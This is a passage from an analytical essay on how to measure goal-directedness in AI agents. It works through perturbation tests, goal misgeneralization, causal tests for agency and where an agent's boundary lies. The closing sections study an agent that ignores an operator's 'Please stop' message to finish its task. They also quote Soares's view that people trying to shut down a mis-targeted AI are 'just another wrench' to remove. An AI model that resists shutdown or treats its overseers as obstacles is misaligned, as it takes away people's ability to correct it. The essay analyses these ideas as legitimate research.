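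Suppose an observer compares two coding agents using only two kinds of perturbation: a tool failure and a changed specification, where somebody edits what a few of the tests require while the agent is working. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers from tool failures | 95% | 70% |
| Recovers from changed specifications | 40% | 80% |
| Recovery rate with weights 80/20 | 84% | 72% |
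| Recovery rate with weights 20/80 | 51% | 78% |

If tool failures get 80% of the weight, A leads by 12 points. If they get 20%, B leads by 27. To find where the order changes, let *w* be the weight on tool failures. The two recovery rates are equal when

0.95*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*) = 0.70*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*),

which gives *w* = 0.40/0.65, or about 62%. The weights also affect the verdict on each agent separately. With a threshold of 80%, A passes if tool failures get at least 73% of the weight, and B passes only if they get none.

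A team whose servers keep crashing would sensibly choose A, and a team whose client keeps changing the requirements would sensibly choose B.

If A recovered more often than B from both kinds of perturbation, it would rank higher under any weights. An observer could also skip the weights and judge each agent by its lowest recovery rate, which would put B ahead, 70% to 40%. That ranking would still depend on which perturbations the observer included.

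### Rankings of real agents

Zhu and colleagues found a reversal like this one. With the prompt that warned of failures, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 75.5% of tasks in which a tool gave an error message on the first call, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 65.25%. When the first call gave wrong output without an error message, Claude completed 27.75% and Gemini 43.25%. An observer who used only these two kinds of fault would rank Claude higher if error messages carried more than about 60% of the weight, and Gemini higher if they carried less. Each figure comes from 400 tasks, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

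Without the warning in the prompt, Gemini led on all four kinds of fault, though on one by only a single point, so no choice of weights could have put Claude first. The wording of the prompt therefore determined whether the weights could affect the ranking, even though few people would think of it as part of the perturbation distribution.

How robust a model looks also depends on the tasks being perturbed. Xu and colleagues applied their twelve kinds of perturbation to ten models on two benchmarks: APEX-Agents, which consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which consists of jobs that involve several software applications. They ranked the models on each benchmark by the share of their score they lost, and the two rankings were almost unrelated. For instance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost similar shares on Toolathlon (25% and 24%), but on APEX-Agents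 Pro lost 4% and Flash lost 47%.

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because each benchmark had only 25 tasks. GLM-5.2, for example, lost 56% of its score on Toolathlon, the most of any model, but it had completed only 4 of the 25 tasks without perturbations. If it had completed 3, the loss would have been about 41%.

Similar evidence exists for models that answer questions rather than act as agents. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single perturbation of the prompt changed the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. This figure may make the effect sound larger than it is, because even a swap between two nearly tied models counts as a change.

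The same problem arises in much simpler systems. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a simulated grid in which every cell follows the same fixed rule and some patterns keep their shape as they move. They hid parts of the grid so that nearby cells got no information from them. Of four patterns, O2u survived longest on average across ten environments with hidden regions, and it tended to turn away from those regions.

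They then hid small patches inside the patterns themselves. A patch at the centre of O2u's leading edge killed it, but no patch killed another pattern, K6s. Some patches made K6s change into a different pattern or grow without limit, so K6s is the sturdiest of the four only if the target is "not dead".

### New conditions can change which goal fits

Changing the perturbations can also change which target seems to explain the behaviour. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares imagines aliens watching early humans, who seem to be trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Then people invent birth control, and it becomes clear that they wanted other things, such as good meals and warm nights, which used to lead to more descendants. The aliens could have spent thousands of years studying how humans coped with droughts and predators without discovering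 this, because humans with either goal would have responded to those perturbations in the same way.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same effect in CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Only the coin gave reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level.

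When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles competently. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that in new conditions an agent keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

The game generated a new layout for each training level, but no amount of variation in the enemies and obstacles could show an observer whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Only moving the coin could show that, and this perturbation had a weight of zero in training. When the experimenters gave it a small weight, by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin.

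Researchers have since tried to make better use of such rare levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes agents in a maze where the cheese is usually in one corner. Some training methods make the informative levels come up more often, and in some cases this reduced goal misgeneralization.

An average recovery rate can hide an agent's failures when the coin is moved. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random coin positions. Suppose it always gets the coin in the usual position, and an observer moves the coin in a fraction *w* of runs. Its recovery rate for the target "has the coin" is then about 1 − 0.41*w*. With a threshold of 80%, the agent counts as directed at the coin if the observer moves the coin in less than about 49% of runs.

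A separate figure for the levels with moved coins is much more informative, especially next to a baseline. A program that only moved or jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50% of those levels, so the trained agent was hardly better than one that ignored the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the internal state of agents trained on CoinRun didn't represent the coin at all.

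Even a perturbation that separates two goals can mislead. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that it was pursuing colour rather than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and got the same result with a red line. With a green line, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. Their training differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting values and its training levels. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and most agents seem to have learned to find the line through one of these two colour channels. An observer who tried only a red line would have concluded that the agents preferred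 colour, even though the channel each agent used depended largely on chance during training.

The verdict on the agent in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also depends on the perturbation. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change how well the agent headed for the goal square. But when the experimenters added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. An observer who had only rotated grids would have overestimated how consistently the agent pursued its goal.

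### When nearly identical policies get different scores

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does, has a related weakness. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, because MEG depends only on the situations a system actually encounters.

Suppose two agents each make 21 decisions between two options. One goes left at the first step and the other goes right, but they otherwise follow the same rule. Left is the better first move if the goal is cheese. After a left turn, the rule always picks the one best move, while after a right turn it picks moves at random. The agent that goes left gets the maximum score of about 14.6, or 0.69 per decision. The other can score at most 0.69, for its first move, because no goal predicts random moves better than chance.

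If an observer picked up each agent and put it on the other side, the agents would behave identically from then on. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such interventions might help distinguish true goals, which should keep predicting behaviour in new conditions, from goals that only happen to fit the usual ones. They leave this to future work.

### Lacking the goal or lacking the ability

An agent that doesn't recover from a perturbation may lack the goal, or it may have the goal but lack the skill. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task after a perturbation, although it had completed the same task without one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and an agent that doesn't notice a false number can't correct it, whatever its goal.

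Similarly, the language model agent made more mistakes as the grids got bigger and had more walls. It would be odd to conclude that the agent was less directed toward reaching the goal square on a big grid.

Whether an agent lacks the goal or only the skill matters for predicting what it will do later. If it lacks only the skill, a better model in the same harness may suddenly make it very persistent. But the ability to recover from faults doesn't necessarily improve along with the ability to complete tasks. Among the open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in completing undisturbed tasks, but only about 5 points in recovering from faults.

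Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate goal from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random actions.

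Their tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. There were four main tasks:

- build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them
- given the heights, work out how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible
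- plan and build two such towers, although each action has a 20% chance of being swapped for a random one and the replies sometimes include irrelevant text from Wikipedia
- do the same without knowing the heights in advance

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested each step separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the whole task with errors of that size. If the real towers were worse than the simulated ones, the model had not fully used its ability to measure.

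Most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap.

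High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers when that was all they had to do, but were no better than the other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on the combined task, but scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

The same calculation also applies to agents A and B from the invented example. A recovers from 40% of changed specifications and B from 80%. Suppose tests of the separate steps predict 45% for A and 98% for B, and random actions would succeed 5% of the time. A then scores (40 − 5)/(45 − 5) = 0.88, and B scores (80 − 5)/(98 − 5) = 0.81. By this measure A is slightly more goal-directed, even though it recovers half as often.

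The method assumes that models try hard on the small tasks. If a model is careless on those too, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measure goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might have another goal, such as finishing quickly.

Their results are some evidence against the idea that rankings always depend on the conditions. The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether models would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Perhaps rankings become more stable once ability is controlled for, since different perturbations call for different skills. But all these tasks involved the same simulated blocks, and the models are now old, so the question is far from settled.

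### Weighting every possible environment

It might seem that an observer could avoid choosing perturbations by including all of them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did something similar in 2007 when they defined universal intelligence, a score for how well an agent does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and *V* is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

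But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or, in the theory, on the reference machine that runs it. For any two reference machines, *K* can differ by at most a fixed amount, which is the same for every environment. Even so, a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that any policy a computer can carry out, even one that repeats the same action forever, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen reference machine. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to environments where the first departure from that policy ends all reward for good. They also showed that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, can score close to the minimum if its own reference machine differs from the one used to judge it.

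Nobody would pick such a machine by accident, and most people would reject it once they saw how it worked. But to reject it, they need a view about which environments deserve weight, and the formula doesn't include one.

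## Where does the system end and its environment begin?

Legg and Hutter's formula has separate symbols for the agent and the environment, so anyone using it must first decide what belongs to each. Soares's approach requires the same decision. Flint avoids it by judging only whole closed systems, such as a robot together with the vase it is moving.

Flint does allow that some systems divide more easily than others, and uses "duality" to mean how clearly an observer can separate the part that optimizes from the part it optimizes. The robot and the vase have a lot of duality. The robot can cope if somebody moves the vase, but many small changes to the robot would stop it from working.

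A tree has almost none. It keeps growing if somebody cuts off a branch, and it can sprout a new trunk if somebody cuts it down. Its DNA might seem to be the part in charge, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the cells that read it and the roots and leaves that supply them. Natural selection explains where the seed came from, but it isn't a part of the patch of ground where the tree is growing. (One of Flint's readers objected that a tree might be goal-directed anyway, since it presumably needs some model of its surroundings even if no separate part of it does the optimizing.)

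Flint gives a similar answer about Filan's example of the liver and its owner's bank balance. Flint considers the person and the economy together an optimizing system, but thinks there need not be an answer to whether the liver is an optimizer. It is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. Real agents are made of the same stuff as their surroundings. The coding agent, for example, may run on the same computer as the code it repairs, and it may be able to edit the file that holds its own settings. That file is then both part of the agent and one of the things it acts on.

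### From the whole back to a part

Judging only whole systems is a problem because people usually make decisions about parts. A company decides whether to release a model, not the model plus every computer, customer and code base it will interact with. If something goes wrong, engineers want to know which component to replace. Knowing that the world with the model in it is an optimizing system helps them very little, especially if the world without the model was one too.

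In a comment on Flint's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed a way to apply its ideas to individual parts of a system. Shah defines a task as an environment plus a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for that target. The object performs better if the whole reaches the target faster and withstands more perturbations. Its intelligence is more general if it can solve more tasks of more kinds. On this account, a program is a goal-directed AI system if it would solve some interesting task in some environment.

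This works well for the coding agent. A code base with 12 failing tests doesn't repair itself, but once somebody adds the agent, it reliably ends up with no failing tests.

The liver causes the same trouble here as it does for the baseline comparison. If the environment is the economy plus a person who has no liver, a liver counts as solving the task of earning money. Shah's measure of generality helps a little, because a liver only works in environments that already contain the rest of a person. But a power cable turns a huge variety of idle computers into optimizing systems, so by this measure it would be one of the most general intelligences.

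Another idea identifies the optimizer by its fragility. The whole system should survive changes to the thing it optimizes, but break if somebody damages the part that does the optimizing. One reader pointed out that a well-built AI should keep working if a server fails, and concluded that the idea is a useful heuristic but not a definition.

Suppose the coding agent runs on three servers, any one of which is enough. An observer switches them off one at a time, restarting each before the next, and the agent always finishes its job. By the fragility criterion, none of the servers is part of the agent, although it stops if all three are off. The observer could test combinations instead, but 20 components have about a million combinations. Even a complete search would count too much as part of the agent, because the job also fails without electricity or if somebody deletes the only copy of the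 code base the agent is supposed to repair.

### Agents as systems that adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note that Flint does not specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent, and they propose a test to find it. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to prices.

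This interference differs from the perturbations discussed so far. An observer might perturb a heated room by opening a window, then see whether the temperature recovers. Kenton and colleagues would instead change what the heater does, for example by rewiring it so that switching it on cools the room.

Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of a row of three squares and tries to go left or right. The ice is slippery, so it ends up on the side it aimed for with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability

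0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

where the second term covers the lucky case in which it slips to the left and the cheese is there. Aiming left gives 0.30. The next table shows what happens if somebody changes the ice or moves the cheese.

| Chance of going where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Gets cheese if it aims right | Gets cheese if it aims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
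| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change should switch to the left in the two middle rows. A mechanical mouse that always goes right would do as well as the real one in the first row, but changing the ice or the cheese would show the difference between them.

Kenton and colleagues make this precise with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables get a new value in every run: which way the mouse aims, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that sets its value. The rule for the mouse's aim is its policy, the rule for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the rule for getting the cheese is how often the cheese is on the right.

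Picking up the mouse during one run and putting it on the left changes an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to adjust its policy. A mouse that learns from earlier runs can adapt if somebody makes the ice slipperier in every run, which changes a mechanism. The experimenter therefore varies one mechanism, holds all the others fixed, waits for the mouse to finish learning, and checks whether its policy has changed.

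The mouse responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so the experimenter needs a further test to find out whether it values its position for its own sake or only as a means to the cheese. The experimenter cuts the link between position and cheese, for example by handing out cheese at random wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. The model contains nothing that the cheese could be a means to, so the cheese counts as the goal.

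The experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's aim and its position. If the mouse's policy still responded to the cheese's location after that, it couldn't be doing so for the sake of the consequences, because its choices would no longer have any.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which agent each belongs to. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent always chooses the best policy available to it and that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any rule. No real mouse or language model meets the first condition, so in practice an experimenter would have to look for changes in roughly the right direction and then decide how much change is enough.

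### Thermostats and frozen policies

If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. So a thermostat alone isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict about most policies produced by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen after training, so it doesn't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. Training with those effects would have produced a different policy, so they count the training process as an agent. They consider this an important insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

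An observer has to draw the boundary in time as well as space, by deciding how much of a system's history to include. A reader of the paper asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the authors replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The author hoped to find a way to distinguish such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again.

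The same reader objected that the test only works once somebody has divided the variables into object-level ones and mechanisms, and that physical systems don't come with such labels. The author replied that a repeated game provides a natural division, because some things change in each round and others persist. That seems right for the mouse, but it is less clear for a coding agent that does one long job and never repeats it.

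Excluding frozen policies also seems too strict for predicting harm. The agent in CoinRun still avoided enemies and obstacles competently after its training ended. Learning that a target-seeking torpedo's agency belongs to its designers would do little to help someone in its path. The perturbation test and Kenton and colleagues' test measure different things, since a torpedo can recover from many perturbations and still fail to adapt if somebody connects its rudder backwards.

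An observer who includes the process that created a system can also notice an influence they would otherwise miss. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to a user. Earlier work had suggested rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers fitted that model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommended content would change the model, and therefore the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

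Language models make the verdict on frozen policies less clear, because they can adapt without any change to their weights, the numbers they learned in training. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe four levels of adaptation, taken from Dennett: evolution, experience, planning, and learning from others. They think language models probably belong on the highest level, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt.

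If a note in the coding agent's prompt warns that the command for running the tests now deletes them, a good model will stop using that command. So it may pass Kenton and colleagues' test for agency without retraining, at least for changes that somebody tells it about or that it can discover. An observer who changed the command and left no note might see the model delete the tests and conclude that it isn't an agent.

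### The verdict depends on which variables the observer includes

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can identify different decisions and goals depending on which variables the model includes. In their example, somebody draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds the thermometer, and its readings are then correct or not.

| Variables in the model | What counts as the decision | What counts as the goal |
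|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

None of these is unreasonable. A designer chooses a blueprint both to get the right kind of thermometer and to get correct readings. The middle row may be puzzling on its own, because a thermometer can't decide anything. The model in that row leaves out the designer's blueprint, so the procedure assigns the designer's decision to the thermometer, which comes next.

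Leaving things out of the model can also make an agent disappear. MacDermott and colleagues imagine a man deciding whether to turn on a garden sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around the garden.

The choice of variables can change the number of agents too. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each action. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 3 for going left and 5 for going right, so the actor goes right. If we raise the real reward for going left to 8 but hold the critic's predictions fixed, the actor still goes right. Only the critic responds directly to the new reward, because its score is minus the square of its prediction error. Once the critic has learned to predict 8 for going left, the actor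 goes left.

If the model includes all of this, Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents. The actor tries to get the highest prediction, and the critic tries to make accurate predictions. If the model leaves out the critic's predictions and score, the procedure finds a single agent that tries to get reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, although the second is less detailed.

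They reject another description, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is just a mechanism, even though the actor only does what the critic recommends. The program as a whole plainly steers towards reward. But the critic's only goal is to make accurate predictions, so an analyst using this description would wrongly conclude that nothing in the program is trying to influence the reward. The procedure reveals the mistake because the actor's policy also adapts to changes in how its choices affect the prediction it gets. So an observer has some freedom in drawing boundaries, but can still draw them badly.

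The procedure has trouble with agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues give an example in which it merges a human and a robot helper into one agent. They consider this an error and hope to fix it. The procedure would also merge two models in the coding agent if one wrote code, the other reviewed it, and both aimed at passing the tests. Treating them as one agent might be more useful in that case, since they run in the same harness.

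### How the boundary changes the best policy

The mathematics of reinforcement learning requires a boundary between agent and environment, which makes the field a good place to see what moving that boundary does. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that learn to play Atari games. The games produce high-resolution pictures, which software usually shrinks before they reach the network that chooses the moves. An observer can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as the agent's first step in processing the image, without changing anything the program does.

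However, the best possible policy may differ. In a simplified version of an example from Jiang, an agent presses one of two buttons, and then a screen shows the letter A or B. The first button produces an A 60% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The agent then gets a reward of 1 if it names the letter correctly, and nothing otherwise.

If the agent can read the letter, it always gets the reward, so it has no reason to prefer either button. If the shrinking makes the letter illegible, its best policy is to press the second button and always answer "A", which earns 0.9 on average.

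An observer who counts the shrinking as part of the environment will say that the agent receives illegible pictures and that pressing the second button is optimal. An observer who counts it as part of the agent will say that the pictures the agent receives are legible, and that either button is fine as long as the agent reads them. Jiang uses the original example to show that an expert's demonstrations can be useless to a learner with a blurrier view. The expert might press the first button every time, since it can always read the letter anyway.

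The choice of boundary affects any measure that compares an agent with the best it could have done. For example, Everitt and colleagues' formula divides the agent's improvement over random actions by the improvement it would make by fully using its abilities. In this game, random answers earn 0.5, and an agent that presses the second button and always says "A" earns 0.9. If its abilities start after the shrinking, it scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1. If they include the legible picture, it scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 and seems not to be fully using them.

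Jiang also describes an extreme boundary, where the environment's state includes the outcome of every future random event. Nothing is then random, so the best policy is that of an agent that knows every coin toss in advance, and any real agent looks very poor by comparison.

Other quantities don't depend on the boundary. Jiang points out that the average reward of a fixed policy is the same wherever the boundary is drawn, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times and adding up the rewards. In the game with the letters, every observer would agree that a given program earns 0.9, even though they disagree about what it could have earned.

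### A stick, a script and a statistical boundary

The same freedom exists outside computer science. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025), which argues more broadly that agency is relative to an observer's choices, reports the AI researcher Anna Harutyunyan's discussion of a person with a stick, an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. Harutyunyan notes that the boundary could plausibly go around the person alone or around the person and the stick, depending on the activity. The stick works almost like a longer arm for someone feeling their way through a dark room, but it is an object like any other for someone carving it.

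*The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the division between actions and observations can also shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. The coding agent might write a script that restarts the database. At first the script is something the agent works on and has to read and correct. An hour later the agent runs the script without checking it, much as it runs the tools that came with the harness.

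Statistics don't settle where the coding agent ends and its environment begins. Abel and colleagues mention the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows these variables learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. The coding agent has at least two such boundaries, which are equally good by this test. The text that goes into and out of the language model roughly separates the weights from everything else. The commands and results that pass between the harness and the rest of the computer separate the model and harness from the code base.

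### A language model and its harness

An observer could include or leave out several parts of the coding agent: the weights, the prompt, the memory (say, a file of notes), the tools and the rest of the harness. We have so far counted the harness as part of the system, and that choice can determine the verdict.

Suppose the database that the tests need crashes during the job. In a single attempt, the model recovers from the crash and gets the tests to pass 30% of the time. The harness allows three independent attempts, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If the threshold is 50%, the model on its own is not goal-directed with respect to passing the tests, but the model with its harness is.

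Both verdicts can come from the same records. In 1,000 crashes, the first attempt succeeds about 300 times, the second 210 and the third 147. An observer who treats only the model as the system counts 300 recoveries, and regards the other 357 as cases where the environment gave the model another chance. An observer who includes the harness counts all 657. As with Jiang's fixed policy, both observers agree on how often the tests pass in the end.

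The figure of 66% depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of crash. The model recovers from one kind 60% of the time and never recovers from the other. Its average for a single attempt is still 30%. With three attempts, the rate is only

½ × (1 − 0.4³) + ½ × 0 = 0.468,

or about 47%, because a harness can't help with a problem that the model never solves. The verdict is then negative for both boundaries. Observers who know only the single-attempt rate can't work out what the harness adds, and would have to test the two together.

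The time limit also matters. If each attempt takes 50 minutes, the two-hour limit allows only two complete attempts. If the attempts are independent, the success rate is then 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which barely passes.

Removing each part in turn doesn't show how much of the 66% belongs to it. Without the model, the harness restarts nothing useful and the rate is 0%, so removing the model lowers the rate by 66 points. Removing the harness lowers it by 36. These losses add up to 102 points, which is more than the total of 66. One solution is to average each part's contribution over the order in which the parts are added. The model contributes 30 points if it comes first and 66 if it comes second, for an average of 48. The harness contributes 0 or 36, for an average of 18. These shares add up to 66, but they don't determine where the agent ends, and a similar calculation for the liver wouldn't either.

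In practice, it often helps to draw the boundary around the parts that will stay together. If a company sells the model and the harness as one product, its customers will use a system that recovers 66% of the time. If it publishes the weights, other people will put them in their own harnesses, and a test of the bare model may badly understate how persistent the resulting system will be. For example, raising the number of independent attempts from three to ten would bring the recovery rate to 97% without changing the model.

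The boundary also determines which perturbations are fair. Suppose the coding agent recovers only 20% of the time if somebody deletes its file of notes. An observer who thinks of the notes as part of the agent might leave this out, as most people would leave out brain damage when testing how determined a person is. The recovery rate from the three original perturbations is still 90%. An observer who thinks of the notes as just another file on the computer would include the deletion, and with equal weights the rate becomes

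(0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.725.

With the original threshold of 80%, the agent passes for the first observer and fails for the second.

Whether the prompt counts as part of the system matters even more. Suppose someone edits the prompt halfway through the job, replacing the instruction to pass tests with one to write a user manual, and the model starts writing the manual. If the prompt belongs to the environment, the edit is a perturbation from which the system fails to recover. If the prompt belongs to the system, the edit has created a new system with a different target, and the old one may have been as persistent as ever. The person who edited the prompt can also be counted as part of either the system or the environment.

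## Are an AI agent's operators part of its environment?

A coding agent has repaired 7 of 12 failing tests when its operator types "Please stop", and the agent stops. Whether it has passed the perturbation test depends on whether the observer counts the operator as part of the agent's environment.

The observer might put the operator in the environment, along with the missing packages and crashing databases. The message is then a perturbation, and the target is still "all 200 tests pass". Since 5 tests are still failing when the two hours are up, the agent has failed to recover.

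The observer might instead say that the agent's target is whatever the operator currently asks for. For the first hour, that was a passing test suite. Now it is for the agent to do nothing, so the agent has reached its target by stopping.

The observer might also treat the operator and the agent as one system. The operator's message is then an internal event, like a message from the harness to the model. If the operator stopped the job because the client had cancelled the project, the system did well, because it avoided wasting an hour. But the observer can't infer anything about the model alone from this, since the system would have done just as well if the operator had cut the power.

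Now suppose that the agent ignores the message and gets all the tests to pass with ten minutes to spare.

| Where the observer puts the operator | The agent stops | The agent carries on |
|---|---|---|
| In the environment (target: all tests pass) | Failure | Success |
| Outside, as the source of the target (target: what the operator now asks) | Success | Failure |
| Inside the system | No verdict on the model alone | No verdict on the model alone |

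If the operator counts as part of the environment, an agent can get a perfect goal-directedness score only by ignoring people who tell it to stop. A developer who used that score to choose which agents to keep would select for disobedience, probably without meaning to.

Counting the operator as part of the system is useful for some questions. Suppose the agent alone recovers from 60% of database crashes, and the operator repairs the database by hand in 75% of the other cases. Together they recover from 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 90%. A manager who wants to know whether the agent and operator will finish on time needs the 90% figure, while one who wants to leave the agent running unattended overnight needs the 60% figure.

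### How often the operator says stop

The difference between the two targets shows up in the recovery rate only if the operator sends stop messages often enough. For example, two coding agents might both get the tests to pass in 90% of perturbed runs if nobody stops them. The operator sends a stop message in half of the runs, which one agent always obeys and the other always ignores. As before, the test suite passes by luck in 5% of runs if nobody is working on it.

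The obedient agent's recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 47.5% for the target "all tests pass", and 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 1 = 95% for the target "what the operator now asks". The next table adds the other agent and a baseline with no agent.

| Target | Obedient agent | Disobedient agent | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
| What the operator now asks | 95% | 45% | 52.5% |

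With a threshold of 80%, each agent passes for one target and fails for the other. The disobedient agent does worse at what the operator asks than having no agent would, because every request to stop is met when there is no agent.

That high baseline is a problem if the observer looks only at runs in which the operator tells the agent to stop. An agent that crashed on receiving the message would look just as obedient as one that understood it. To tell them apart, the observer also needs runs in which the operator asks for something that takes work, such as writing a user manual instead of making the repairs.

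If the operator says stop in only 5% of runs, the obedient agent scores about 86% for passing tests and 91% for doing what the operator asks. The disobedient agent scores 90% and 86%. Both agents now pass for both targets, so an observer could conclude that the disobedient agent is directed at doing what its operator asks, although it has never obeyed an order to stop. Reporting separately on the runs that include a message to stop would prevent this.

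Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) behaves similarly. Suppose the operator's message is either "carry on" or "stop", and the agent always obeys. If the two messages are equally common, the scores are the same as for the mouse that obeyed the coloured lights: 0 if passing tests is the only target variable, and 0.69 if the observer also includes the message. If only one message in a hundred is "stop", the scores are 0.64 and 0.69. Including the message still gives the better prediction, but an observer with a few dozen runs could easily miss the difference.

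### "Just another wrench"

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares treats an AI's operators as part of its environment. Soares argues that training a system to do longer and harder tasks also trains a general skill at removing whatever wrenches the world throws into its plans. If people then discover that the system is pursuing the wrong target and try to shut it down, they are "just another wrench" for it to remove.

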